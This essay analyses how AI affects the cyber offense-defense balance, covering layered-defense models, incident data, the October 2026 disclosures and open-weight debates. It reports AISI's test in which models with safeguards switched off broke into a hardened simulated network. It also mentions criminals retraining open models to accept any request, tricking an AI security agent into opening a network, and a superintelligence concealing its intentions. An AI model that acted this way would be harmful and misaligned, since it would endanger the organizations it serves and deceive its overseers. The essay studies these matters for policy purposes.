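An unpatched flaw matters less if other defenses stop the attacker who uses it. In *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2026), a paper for the Workshop on the Economics of Information Security, Lohn calculates that small improvements in layered defenses can offset exponential growth in the number of attacks. If so, an organization could limit its losses long before defenders have found and patched every flaw.

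His simplest model assumes that an attacker has to get past every one of n defenses. Each defense fails with probability p, and attackers make N independent attempts. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds is

L = 1 − (1 − p^n)^N

With ten defenses that each fail 43 percent of the time, five attempts have about a 0.1 percent chance of causing a breach. If attackers make five million attempts instead, the defender can keep the risk at or below that level with 17 more defenses of the same quality. Each added defense lets the defender withstand about 2.3 times as many attempts.

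In another version, the defenses only have to slow intruders down until someone notices them. The chance that one attack gets through n defenses is e^(−λτn), where λ is the rate at which defenders detect intruders and τ is the time it takes to overcome each defense. If both sides speed up equally, λτ stays the same, though attackers can make more attempts. The result is much more sensitive to one side speeding up alone. With ten defenses and λτ = 1, about one attack in 22,000 gets through. If only the attackers become twice as fast, about one in 148 does.

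These versions assume that attackers learn nothing from their failures. In December 2025, Lohn had warned that defense in depth, the strategy of using many layers, could break down against adaptive attackers operating at large scale, according to CSET's *Anthropic’s AI Attack Threatens the Strategy at the Foundation of Cybersecurity* (2025). His later paper models attackers of this kind, and the numbers show why he was worried. Suppose a defense stays broken once an attacker has found a way past it. The average number of failed attempts before the attacker beats all the defenses is then

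n(1 − p) / p

With the ten defenses above, attackers who learn need about 13 attempts, compared with about 4,600 on average for attackers who learn nothing. Adding defenses still helps against attackers who learn, but the number of attempts they need grows only in proportion to the number of defenses.

What can still save the defender is detection. If an attempt goes unnoticed with probability u, and N_A attackers each run a campaign, the chance that at least one gets through all the defenses undetected is

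L = 1 − (1 − u^(n(1−p)/p))^(N_A)

Lohn's example has 15 defenses, each with a 5 percent chance of failing, and defenders have a 5 percent chance of noticing each attempt. Even 100,000 attackers have less than a 5 percent chance of a single success. Doubling the number of defenses or the detection rate would cut that chance to roughly one in 100 million.

The same formula gives a much worse result for an organization where few people read the alerts. If it has the same 15 defenses but notices only 1 percent of attempts, a single attacker has about a 6 percent chance of getting through, and at least one of 100 attackers is almost certain to succeed. Lohn's result is good news mainly for organizations with capable security staff, and Murphy and Stone are worried about the others. AI could help those organizations by reading the alerts they can't hire people to read.

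Some of the model's assumptions favor defenders. In the model, attackers don't share what they learn, and defenders who discover an intruder repair everything that person broke. One simplification favors attackers, because the model leaves out the fact that changing a stolen password also stops other attackers who had it.

The most doubtful assumption is that the layers of defense fail independently. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 finds an administrator's password that opens every layer. The chance of success per attempt then can't fall below 0.1 percent, however many layers the defender adds, and 5,000 attempts are more than 99 percent likely to produce a breach. Lohn also notes that each added layer can slow down work or annoy users. He offers the models as a starting point for thinking about scale, not as a final answer on whether AI favors offense.

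### Signs that the transition is ending

The number of newly published flaws is a poor sign of progress. The OpenJS Foundation, which supports widely used JavaScript projects, paused all its security operations from September 17 to October 6 because the unpaid volunteers who do most of this work needed a break (Gascón 2026, *Newsletter #017*). The foundation published no flaws during the pause, but its software did not become safer. September was still its busiest month up to then, with 34 flaws published.

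Counting every flaw equally is also misleading. *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common* (Tsarfaty and Begam, 2026) found that real attacks concentrate on a small group of high-impact flaws. Defenders could fix half of all known flaws and barely reduce the risk if they left those open.

A better sign would be fewer exploitable flaws in the systems people use. Every few months, testers could attack a random sample of live networks, with permission and a fixed budget, and record how many they got into. They would need to use the best open model available each time. An old model would succeed less often as defenders fixed the flaws it could find, even if attackers with newer models were still getting in as often as before. If the share of successful attacks kept falling through several generations of models, the transition would probably be ending for such networks. Epoch could repeat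 its Firefox experiment in the same way. If the cost of an attack rose from $1,000 to $100,000 despite better models, that would be good evidence that the transition was ending for browsers.

Researchers could also use the overlap between separate searches to estimate how many flaws remain. If two independent teams each find 100 flaws in a program and 10 are the same, the total is probably around 100 × 100 / 10 = 1,000. If 80 are the same, the total is around 125, and the teams have found most of them. Teams that use similar models will tend to find the same flaws, which makes the estimate too low. Researchers can't use the duplicates in Anthropic's ledger this way without knowing who else found each flaw and how.

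Falling losses would be more direct evidence, but the total can fall while slow adopters' losses rise. Suppose large companies' yearly losses fall from $8 billion to $4 billion while small organizations' losses rise from $2 billion to $4 billion. The total falls by a fifth, even though small organizations' losses double. For them, the transition is ending only when their own losses fall and stay down as new models come out. Even then, the cause could be arrests or more victims refusing to pay ransoms, so the loss figures would be more convincing if testers also found these organizations' networks harder to break into.

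## Typical losses, rare catastrophes and what the record can show

Britain's NCSC said attackers' use of AI rose markedly in the autumn of 2026, but it didn't say how many attacks it had seen. Judging the balance by typical losses requires that number. Even a complete list of attacks would be little help in judging the risk of catastrophe, because a few months or years may well pass without one even if the risk is high.

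### What the official figures count

*UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC described the rise on November 24. Organizations in several sectors had reported incidents involving "agentic offensive frameworks," software for authorized security tests that attackers now use to run AI agents. Attackers reportedly used one of these frameworks, Artex, to compromise the European Commission in October, and the FBI has warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups use it. The NCSC says such attacks are cheap largely because attackers can combine the frameworks with capable open models or with illegally resold access to AI services.

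Three weeks earlier, experts had not yet seen a rise in exploitation to match the surge in patches, according to Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. Both statements can be true because the patches fix newly discovered flaws, while in the attacks the NCSC described, "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel." Attackers often needed only a forgotten key or an unprotected interface. In September, Sanabria (2026), in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, had seen no increase in the use of zero-days and guessed that attackers didn't need them while years-old flaws still worked. A count of zero-day attacks would therefore miss most of the autumn rise.

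The size of that rise is hard to judge. Suppose AI helps with 100 attacks every month. If investigators recognize it in 10 attacks in August and 30 in November, because they have learned what the popular frameworks look like, the recorded number triples without any real increase. The NCSC named six frameworks and called their activity noisy and easy to detect, so attacks with quieter tools could go uncounted. Attackers might also have carried out some of these attacks by hand. Even so, this is the best official evidence of growth so far, and newer than the September observation that attacks had not grown along with patches.

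Other sources from 2026 have different gaps. Telecompaper's *NCSC warns hostile states are increasing attacks on critical infrastructure* gives the agency's count of infrastructure incidents. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) is part of an annual review covering the year to August. In February, Bengio and colleagues cited AI companies' own analyses of misuse. In *Microsoft Patch Tuesday July 2026*, Ullrich (2026) counted the flaws fixed in one month's updates.

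| Source | What it counts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| NCSC statement, November | Reports of AI-assisted attacks since September | The number, the cost, and attacks in which nobody recognized AI |
| Telecompaper | More than 200 infrastructure incidents in the year to May, about 75 percent linked to hostile states | Whether attackers used AI, the cost, and incidents the NCSC didn't handle |
| NCSC annual review | Threats from September 2025 to August 2026 | The autumn rise and the October disclosures |
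| Bengio and colleagues | Misuse that AI companies detected | Attackers running open models on their own machines |
| Ullrich | 622 flaws in Microsoft products, two of them already exploited | Breaches, and exploitation after the patches came out |

None of these sources gives the cost of AI-enabled attacks. Bengio and colleagues found that AI-enabled scams, fraud and blackmail were well documented, but that there was little systematic data on how common or severe they were. Insurers have good reason to record costs carefully, but their claims data cover only insured losses. In the earlier example, a hospital shutdown cost the hospital $20 million and everyone else $180 million. Claims on a policy covering only the hospital's own losses would record at most a tenth of the total.

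Frequent events can support a reliable average. If the NCSC handled 200 infrastructure incidents in a year and they were independent, chance would usually move the count by less than 28 either way. A rise to 260 the next year would be hard to attribute to chance. To tell how much of the rise involved AI, the agency would also have to record whether attackers used it in each case.

### The October disclosures

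In October 2026, so many critical vulnerabilities became public in quick succession that people began to call the month "Black October." *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes it as the moment when the cyber risks of AI models started to materialize. Whether that is right depends on whether one looks at the flaws researchers disclosed, the systems attackers breached or the harm that followed.

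The best-known disclosure was PHP2Shell, a pair of flaws that could let an attacker run code on web servers using PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites. Silcock (2026), in *Is this the new cyber normal?*, recounts that researchers at two security companies, Calif and Wiz, separately found both flaws and built exploits with the help of frontier models. For one of the flaws, AI added only the exploit, because outside auditors had already found the flaw in 2024. PHP's maintainers had not fixed it, partly because nobody could work out how to exploit it.

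The maintainers meant to keep the details private until a patch was ready, but information leaked and they brought the release forward by a day, to October 21. Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* that attackers made their first attempts on October 17 and that mass activity began soon after the patches appeared.

Another flaw, in the software-development platform GitLab, received the maximum severity score of 10. Dowling (2026) notes in *PHP2Shell was exploited before the patch shipped* that it had existed since 2014 and affected organizations that run their own GitLab servers. An attacker used it against Alpine Linux, a project that maintains a widely used operating system. The case is hard to classify because Arghire (2026), in *Max-Severity GitLab Vulnerability Exploited Against Alpine Linux*, writes that hackers exploited the flaw, while The Hacker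 News' *Attacker Tried to Exploit Alpine Linux’s GitLab via CVSS 10.0 Flaw* (2026) describes an attempt. Alpine rebuilt its server and found that upgrading GitLab alone had left the underlying flaw, in the Ruby programming language, unpatched. A survey that recorded only whether Alpine had installed the GitLab update would have counted it as safe.

| | PHP2Shell | GitLab flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws disclosed | Two | One |
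| Who was exposed | By one estimate, more than 70 percent of the internet | Organizations running their own servers |
| Exploitation | Attempts from October 17, mass activity after the patches | At least one attempt, against Alpine Linux |
| Systems breached | No reliable total | Accounts of the Alpine case differ |
| Disruption | Many sites offline, including 32 UK government services | Alpine rebuilt its server |

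Dowling reports that most of the 32 UK government services went offline as a precaution while staff installed patches, not because of confirmed breaches. The shutdowns still kept people from using the services, and officials might have avoided some of the shutdowns if they had received the patch before the leak. But counting all 32 services as victims of hacking would greatly overstate what attackers achieved. Some critics quoted by Silcock also argue that PHP2Shell itself was overblown, because AI-written exploits can depend on assumptions that don't hold on real servers.

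In the same week, a power failure at one Google site in London took down 38 cloud services and disrupted many British banks. No attacker was involved, but to a customer who couldn't log in, the outage would have looked the same as an attack.

Disclosures are a poor guide to losses, which also depend on which flaws attackers exploit and how many systems they breach. Of the 622 flaws Ullrich counted in July, attackers had exploited two, or 0.3 percent, by the day the patches came out, and he notes that one of the two was not rated critical. Suppose researchers disclose 1,000 flaws in a month and attackers exploit three of them. If each leads to 200 breaches costing $50,000 apiece, the total loss is $30 million. If one of the three instead leads to 20,000 breaches at the same cost apiece, the total is just over $1 billion, although the number of flaws disclosed and the share exploited are the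 same.

A single break-in can reach that many victims through a shared supplier. In October a ransomware group called n0n broke into a maritime IT services company, then moved into more than 40 port authorities and shipping companies, according to *Supply chain attack lets ransomware group inside 40+ shipping companies* (Cimpanu, 2026). The SolarWinds attackers used a supplier in much the same way before modern AI, so the n0n attack is better evidence about correlated failure than about AI.

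### What three quiet months rule out

Call a cyberattack catastrophic if it does more than $1 billion of damage, the dollar figure in SB 53. Suppose such attacks occur at random at an average rate r, and divide a period of length T into n short intervals. The chance of a catastrophe in any one interval is about rT/n, so the chance of getting through all of them without one is (1 − rT/n)^n. As the intervals get shorter, this approaches

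P(no catastrophe) = exp(−rT)

The highest rate compatible with a quiet period at 95 percent confidence is the one that would leave only a 5 percent chance of seeing nothing:

exp(−rate × time) = 0.05

rate × time = −ln(0.05) ≈ 3

rate ≈ 3 / time

If three months pass without a catastrophe, the upper limit on the rate is about one catastrophe a month. This is not an estimate of the rate, since a rate of zero also fits the record.

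| Time without a catastrophe | Highest rate still compatible with it |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 1 a month |
| 1 year | 3 a year |
| 10 years | 3 a decade |
| 300 years | 1 a century |

By early December 2026, people had been able to download GLM-5.3 for about three months. If no catastrophe happened in that time, that is strong evidence against a prediction of one a week, under which the chance of 13 quiet weeks is about one in 440,000. It is very weak evidence against a prediction of one a year, under which the chance of three quiet months is 78 percent. Someone who had thought one a year and none at all were equally likely should now put the chance of one a year at 44 percent instead of 50.

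The rates that matter for infrastructure rules are lower still. In the earlier power-sector example, the duty to practice restarting the grid was worth its cost if the yearly chance of a disaster was above about 0.8 percent. Ruling out a chance that high would take roughly 375 years without a disaster. Analysts could collect those years faster by pooling three years of records from 125 countries, but only if the countries' risks were independent. If they all run the same control software, one flaw could cause disasters in many of them at once.

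The calculation also assumes a constant rate, which is doubtful while models are improving this quickly. If the rate instead doubles every month, three quiet months are compatible with 0.43 expected catastrophes in the first month, 0.86 in the second and 1.71 in the third, which implies 3.4 in the fourth. Past months are therefore even weaker evidence about the next one when the rate is rising.

The autumn may not have been quiet, either. Lambert points to news in late October that the cryptocurrency exchange Binance had paused withdrawals, with hackers suspected of stealing billions. He considers cryptocurrency a poor indicator of new harm because thieves have long succeeded there. The incident would count as an AI-enabled catastrophe only if the attackers' use of AI made a meaningful difference and theft qualifies as damage. Including it would raise the highest rate compatible with the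 record from one a month to about 1.6.

### AISI's test of a hardened network

Researchers can test whether a model can do something that no criminal has yet done with it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026) reports a test of this kind on Zero Energy, a simulated company network that AISI built with the security firm SpecterOps. The NCSC reviewed the network's design. Zero Energy has stronger security than The Last Ones, the network AISI had used earlier in the year, and its builders did not plant a way in, so the models had to find one themselves.

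| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | Not applicable | Not applicable |

The times and costs come from Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The five hours in the title refer to the fastest run, which cost about $50. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, behavior AISI had not seen before in its simulated networks. AISI had spent five months building Zero Energy and expected it to remain difficult for much longer.

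Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes the conditions, several of which made the task easier than a real attack. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards. The network had automated security controls, but nobody was watching for intruders or responding to them. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended. The models had no passwords, but they began roughly where an attacker would be after getting a foothold inside the network.

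It is harder to tell whether other conditions helped or hindered the models. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, so the models had less to search but also fewer ways in. They had no internet access. AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling" because it thinks the models can probably do more than they showed on this one network.

Twelve successes in 12 runs is strong evidence of capability. By the same reasoning as for quiet months, the highest failure rate compatible with that record is about 22 percent, so GPT-6.2 Astra would probably succeed at least three-quarters of the time on this network under these conditions. AISI also reported the cost, $168, which would deter few criminals. Sanabria had complained that a similar benchmark from the consulting firm Booz Allen left out what an attack would cost and probably left out defenders as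 well.

The lack of defenders is a more serious gap. In Lohn's models, detection is what stops attackers who learn from their failures, and Zero Energy had no one to act on an alert. A good security team would have plenty of time to notice a 15-hour intrusion, but staff at a small company might not look until after the weekend.

AISI's test doesn't measure how often attacks happen. That depends on how many people want to attack, can get a model with its safeguards off, and expect to profit. OpenAI told reporters that it launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards and extra vetting for broader cyber access, so most customers can't use the version AISI tested. But if the usual lag of four to seven months holds, people could download an equally capable open model between March and June 2027. The NCSC says in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026)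 that AI progress "changes the risk calculus for all organisations." That is reasonable advice for anyone planning next year's defenses.

### Why changes in the balance are hard to measure

The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), a rapid expert consultation without formal findings or recommendations, gives several reasons why neither tests nor incident counts have settled the matter. The experts conclude that AI's cyber capabilities are advancing faster than anyone's ability to measure them, and that there is no widely accepted framework for evaluating them or tracking how they change. AISI, for example, needed five months to build a test that two models passed the first time it was used, so the test can now distinguish between them only by speed and cost.

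AI models behave differently from one run to the next, and no one can guarantee what they will do. A tester can estimate how often a model succeeds on one network, but has no general rule for predicting its success on another. AI can also be part of the attack, part of the defense or the target. If a criminal tricks a company's AI security agent into opening the network, an analyst could reasonably record the AI's role as any of the three.

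Cybersecurity was hard to measure before AI, and the consultation's terms of reference mention the "current lack of reliable metrics for cybersecurity." The experts compare the present with the early internet, when companies could easily show what a new product did but struggled to measure its security, so security got less attention. Reporting rules and cyber insurance developed only after major incidents, which suggests that good data may not be available before the first AI-enabled catastrophe.

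Still, the experts expect AI to help attackers more in the near term, with a possible shift toward defenders later. They reason that AI can shorten an attacker's search for targets and flaws, while defenders still have to coordinate people, check alerts and install patches without breaking anything. The argument is plausible and agrees with the NCSC's view of live networks, but it predicts only the direction of the effect, so a government can't use it to estimate whether the near-term cost will be $1 billion or $100 billion.

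### Which evidence suits which policy

Data on average losses work well for judging policies that aim to reduce common losses. Suppose a government pays for security monitoring at 10,000 small businesses, and 300 of them suffer a breach that year, compared with 400 among 10,000 similar businesses without it. A difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance. If each breach costs $50,000, the program saves $5 million and is worth up to $500 per business. Officials could judge update deadlines, two-factor login and subsidized AI tools in the same way, without knowing whether AI favors offense overall.

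The same study would provide almost no information about an attack on a supplier that all 20,000 businesses use. Regulators can still measure how much damage such a failure would do, even when they can't measure how likely it is. After the October shutdowns, officials could record how long each of the 32 government services took to return, which ones had a working alternative, and who went without. The London power failure could show which banks depended on a single site, and the answer would be much the same if an attacker had caused the outage.

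Planned tests can show more. A hospital group could give testers the foothold that AISI's models had, a capable model and a budget of a few hundred dollars, and see whether its security staff noticed in time. The British government has begun something similar on its own networks with Project DROMOS, which used frontier AI to look for weaknesses and found hundreds of potential issues, some of them critical. Repeating the search with each new generation of models could show whether the government is getting safer, which a single search can't do.

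Scenarios are most useful when they specify the scale of the damage. The NCSC thinks it "highly likely" that attackers will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure by 2028. An attack that disrupted one water company's billing system for a day would fulfill that forecast, and so would one that caused a national blackout. A planner deciding how many spare transformers to buy needs to know which regions would lose power and for how long.

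Near misses come closest to supplying the missing probabilities. Suppose regulators receive 20 reports a year of attackers reaching a system that could shut down a region's power, and believe that one in 100 such intrusions would cause a blackout. They would then expect one blackout every five years. If the true share is one in 1,000, the expected rate is one every 50 years, so the estimate depends on that guess. But if the share stays the same and the reports rise from 20 to 40 a year, regulators can tell that the risk has doubled without waiting for a blackout. They would first have to check that the rise didn't come from operators getting better at noticing or reporting intrusions, a doubt that also applies to the NCSC's figures for the autumn.

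## Which disputes are about definitions and which about facts

Some people who disagree about AI and cybersecurity expect much the same events but describe them differently, so better data wouldn't settle their disagreement. An argument from the autumn of 2026 is a good test case because the writer who started it reconsidered about three weeks later whether he had been wrong.

On October 6, Nathan Lambert wrote that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Claude Mythos as an open-weight model in April. He expected clearly more security incidents, which he described as an acceleration, but no step change in risk. His evidence was GLM-5.3, which he considered the first open model to reach Mythos's level. More than a month after Z.ai published its weights, he saw little public evidence that much had changed. He wrote that people who expected open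 models to cripple digital infrastructure had made a "falsifiable prediction" and would probably be wrong.

After the disclosures in late October, many readers wrote to him about the post. On October 30 he said he largely stood by it but was nervous.

### Five writers and what they measured

Lambert looked up three warnings from April to check whether he had been fair. In *How scary is Claude Mythos?*, Rob Wiblin (2026) called Mythos the first model that would be "an actual disaster" in the hands of criminals or hostile states. He spoke two days after the announcement, when about 99 percent of the flaws Anthropic had found were still unpatched. Anthropic had written that such capabilities would soon spread and that the fallout "could be severe." The AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had predicted "chaos," with attackers getting zero-day exploits for nearly all software. Lambert thought Mowshowitz's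 warning the most reasonable of the three.

In August, Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* that he expected criminals to do real damage with open models. But he advised people worried about AI to save their political effort until that damage appeared.

None of the five specified all three of baseline, time horizon and kind of loss, so some entries in this table are inferences from context.

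| Writer | Baseline | Horizon | Kind of loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lambert | Mythos stays restricted after April | About six months, judged by GLM-5.3's first weeks | Disruption across society |
| Wiblin | April 2026, with Mythos in few hands | Immediate, while most flaws are unpatched | A disaster of unstated size |
| Anthropic | Access limited to vetted defenders | The period soon after the capabilities spread | Severe harm to economies, public safety and national security |
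| Mowshowitz | Earlier models, which could rarely build exploits | Until developers patch the most important software | Working attacks on nearly all software |
| Alexander | Ordinary hacking, which already hurts people every day | Until early harm moves governments to act | Losses too sudden or large for a government to respond to |

### What remains once the terms are fixed

Lambert and Mowshowitz disagree less than their words suggest. In *Claude Mythos #2*, Mowshowitz cited a test in which Opus 4.6 turned flaws into working exploits less than 1 percent of the time and Mythos Preview did so 72.4 percent of the time, which he called "a functional difference in kind." Lambert denied a step change in risk. They can both be right, because Mowshowitz was describing what the model can do and Lambert was describing the harm that follows. Lambert's example is the exploit Epoch AI built with GLM-5.3,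 which works only if the attacker also sets up a web page and gets Firefox users to visit it. His view is also compatible with the warning Fasano and colleagues gave about GLM-5.3 a week before his post, since that warning was about capability too.

The problem with the word "fine" was purely verbal. Lambert conceded on October 30 that he should have defined it. He thought it suited readers who already expected a difficult period but understated the trouble to everyone else. This concession doesn't change his forecast. He came closer to a usable definition when he distinguished between technology companies having to work extra hard and public infrastructure "actually going down." That distinction still needs more detail, since 32 British government services went offline in October, mostly because officials took them down to install patches.

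Lambert and Wiblin may disagree about facts. They would if, for example, Wiblin thought an open release in April would probably have led attackers to shut down a hospital network or payment system for several days by October, and Lambert thought it probably would not have. Nobody can directly observe what would have happened, so the best available evidence is what happened after the release of GLM-5.3.

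GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview are close in ability. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, according to *GLM-5.3*, an article on the Donweb blog. But GLM-5.3 arrived more than four months later, after defenders had used Mythos Preview to fix some of the most important software. Mowshowitz also stressed that in April nobody outside Anthropic would have been looking for such attacks. Lambert himself, writing in Interconnects in April, called the delay before open models catch up a "total blessing" and said a large source of his uncertainty was how much people could clean up in that time.

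If defenders used Glasswing's head start to fix most of the flaws that mattered, the quiet weeks after GLM-5.3's release are weak evidence about what an open release of Mythos would have done in April. If they fixed few of them, as the backlog of open-source flaws suggests, conditions in September were much like those in April, and the quiet weeks support Lambert's argument. Critics who say that Glasswing achieved almost nothing therefore strengthen his argument, even if they disagree with him about open models.

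The cost of running a large model also supports Lambert's view. He guessed in April that running a model of Mythos's size would take about 100 high-end chips and $10,000 a day, which would have kept many criminals away. But several weeks is a short time for criminals to adopt a new tool, and investigators often can't tell which model an attacker used. The Donweb article reports Lambert saying that public evidence links most existing attacks to closed models. That evidence is lopsided, because only the developers of closed models can see what their users do. Lambert also acknowledged that he had much to learn about cybersecurity and that it would take years to find out the true answer.

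Anthropic warned only that the fallout "could be" severe, so an autumn without severe fallout would not refute the warning. If the chance of severe fallout was 10 percent, nothing severe would happen nine times out of ten, and the warning would still have been correct. A warning becomes testable when its author gives a probability, a date and a size of loss. Wiblin's "would be" is a stronger claim than Anthropic's "could be," but he gave no date or size of loss either.

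Lambert also complained that the warnings led the federal government to think of Mythos as a cyber weapon. He argued that how people hear a warning matters, whatever its exact words. This is a factual claim about politics, and it could be true even if every warning was accurate.

### Alexander's case for waiting

Alexander expects more harm than Lambert does. He says he would be shocked if defenders avoided even a small disaster of the kind that leads to a ban, but he doesn't want to campaign for a ban now.

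He thinks the public refuses to pay for preparation and then reacts strongly, perhaps too strongly, once something has gone wrong. He cites the September 11 attacks, COVID and the Hugging Face break-in. Because this makes early action politically difficult to argue for, he would reserve it for dangers where it would be too late to act after the first visible harm.

He thinks a takeover by superintelligent AI meets that test because such a system would hide its intentions until it was sure of winning, and learning to prevent this could take years. He doesn't think criminal hacking meets it, because he expects billions of dollars in damage, lawsuits against careless companies and then a panicked ban long before the internet stops working. He also thinks supporters of open weights have a point about freedom, since users can truly own only open models, and that they deserve a chance to show that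 defenders can cope.

Wiblin and Mowshowitz could accept much of this. Mowshowitz defended a company's decision to restrict its own model, while Alexander discussed whether activists should push for a law.

The weak point is that losses can keep growing after the first harm. Suppose attacks with open models cost $1 billion in one quarter and the losses double every quarter. A ban that takes a year would come after $15 billion of losses. Attackers would also still have the models they used to cause the last $8 billion, because nobody can recall published weights. Whether that is tolerable depends partly on how quickly defenders can make those models less useful to attackers.

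Alexander himself raises a stronger objection, which is that bioterrorism attempts are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that a huge attack might become possible before a small one has served as a warning. He replies that AI would probably make attempts more frequent too, and that hacking alone would get people's attention. The same objection applies within cybersecurity. Ransomware is common enough that a worsening trend would show up early, but attacks meant to destroy a power grid are rare, and the first successful one might be the disaster. His case for waiting is therefore much stronger for ordinary crime than for rare, catastrophic attacks.

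Alexander's political forecast is also uncertain. Perrigo (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, describes what followed the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI's staff had not noticed for several days. Safety advocates saw the break-in as a warning shot, but much of the industry responded by campaigning for more openness. Many of the largest technology companies signed the letter against banning open models, and dozens formed the Open Secure AI Alliance to build open-source tools for defense. This is only weak evidence against Alexander's forecast, because closed models had carried out the attack, and a serious attack with an open model would be a fairer test.

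### Saxe's alarm and his calm

An author can seem to contradict himself without having changed his mind if he is using two different measures. In mid-2026 Saxe called GLM-5.2 "the real security emergency," and soon afterward, on July 1, he wrote in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* that the sky was not falling.

The alarmed post compares what attackers could do with GLM-5.2 to what they could do two weeks earlier. A criminal using a closed model had to keep opening fake accounts, and the developer's logs could later reveal the criminal's methods and targets. GLM-5.2 removed both obstacles because a gang could run it on eight high-end chips in a warehouse. The gang could also retrain it to accept any request. Saxe expected an underground market in access to such models and thought highly automated attacks were likely before the end of the year.

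The calm post compares the harm that had already happened with the crisis that supporters of restriction had predicted. Saxe saw attackers using AI mostly for familiar work such as reconnaissance and phishing. Greater capability can coexist with little extra harm. In both posts, he recommended getting AI to defenders faster.

The two posts do disagree about why the months before GLM-5.2 were quiet. The alarmed post suggests that logging helped keep attackers away from the best models. If so, the quiet months partly show that monitoring worked, and they are poor evidence of what criminals will do without it. By July 1, there had been only a few weeks to observe that. The calm post offers another explanation, that skilled attackers could already get in anywhere and had little need of AI.

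If monitoring was holding attackers back, attacks should rise as open models improve, but they should change little if attackers had no need of AI. The rise that Britain's NCSC reported in the autumn fits the monitoring explanation somewhat better, since the agency named capable open models as one reason such attacks are cheap.

### One release and five verdicts

The same facts can support many verdicts, as an invented example shows. Suppose attackers in some country make 1,000 attempts a year before an open-weight release, and 10 percent succeed. After the release they make 2,000 attempts a year, but only 6 percent succeed because defenders have also improved. If only rival models had been available, attackers would have made 1,900 attempts, with the same 6 percent success rate. Some years later, defenders have cut the success rate to 2 percent. Each breach costs $1 million.

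| Situation | Attacks | Success rate | Breaches | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the release | 1,000 | 10% | 100 | $100 million |
| After the release | 2,000 | 6% | 120 | $120 million |
| Rival models alone | 1,900 | 6% | 114 | $114 million |
| Later | 2,000 | 2% | 40 | $40 million |

The yearly chance of a separate $10 billion disaster also rises after the release, from 1 percent to 2 percent, so its expected cost rises from $100 million to $200 million a year.

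| Measure | Change | Who seems to gain | Policy it appears to support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate per attack | From 10% to 6% | Defenders | Wide access to AI |
| Breaches, compared with before | 20 more, or $20 million | Attackers | A danger threshold |
| Breaches, compared with rival models alone | 6 more, or $6 million | Attackers, slightly | Open release, if its benefits exceed $6 million |
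| Breaches in the long run, compared with before | 60 fewer, or $60 million saved | Defenders | Defensive acceleration |
| Expected cost of a disaster | $100 million more | Attackers | Infrastructure rules |

People in this country could reach different conclusions about the offense-defense balance without anyone being wrong. One newspaper could report that attackers' success rate had fallen by 40 percent, and another that breaches had risen by 20 percent.

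Adding up the losses helps, but it isn't enough to choose a policy. Expected losses rise from $200 million a year before the release to $320 million after it, then fall to $240 million in the later period if the chance of disaster is still 2 percent. The country is then worse off than before the release, even though it has 60 fewer breaches a year. It comes out ahead only if the chance of disaster falls below 1.6 percent.

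The example also omits the chance of disaster with rival models alone, which matters more than most of the numbers it includes. Blocking the release saves $6 million a year if rivals would have raised that chance to 2 percent anyway, but $106 million a year if they would have left it at 1 percent. Two analysts who agree on every breach could therefore still differ nearly eighteenfold on the value of a ban.

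The eventual fall to 40 breaches supports a head start only if the head start makes that fall happen sooner. Each year gained would then save $80 million in breaches. Infrastructure rules, as in the earlier power-sector example, may be worth their cost even if tail risk does not rise.

### Evidence that should change minds

Lambert's *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings* (October 25, 2026) lists "What will change our minds?" among the questions for a podcast with his co-host, Florian Brand. The answer depends on which policy someone supports, because each policy relies on a different measure.

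| Policy | Measure it assumes | Evidence that should change its supporters' minds | Evidence that is irrelevant to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight release | Marginal uplift over available models | Harm that attackers could not have done with other models, and that exceeds the harm defenders prevent with the new one | A rise in all AI-enabled attacks, with no comparison |
| Danger threshold | Total risk | Total losses that stay tolerable as stronger open models come out | Proof that one release added little to its rivals |
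| Staged access | Harm during the transition | Fixes that reach users no sooner, or attackers who get an equal model just as early | A forecast that defenders win in the long run |
| Infrastructure rules | Costs to other people, and extreme losses | Drills in which operators without the duties recover just as fast | A fall in ordinary losses |
| Waiting for early harm | Losses too sudden or large to respond to | A first serious attack that does lasting damage, or governments that ignore smaller ones | Billions of dollars in recoverable damage |

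Evidence that is irrelevant to one policy can be decisive for another. For example, a fall in ordinary losses matters little to infrastructure rules but a great deal to a subsidy for small businesses' security. Much of the frustration in these debates probably comes from people offering good evidence about a measure their opponents aren't using.

### Words, facts, values and the burden of proof

One way to test whether a dispute is about definitions is to replace the disputed word with a quantity and see whether anyone still disagrees. Someone who objected to "AI favors attackers" because they were thinking of the success rate per attack may accept "breaches will rise by a fifth next year." Much of the disagreement between Lambert's "fine" and Mowshowitz's "chaos" disappears when quantities replace those words.

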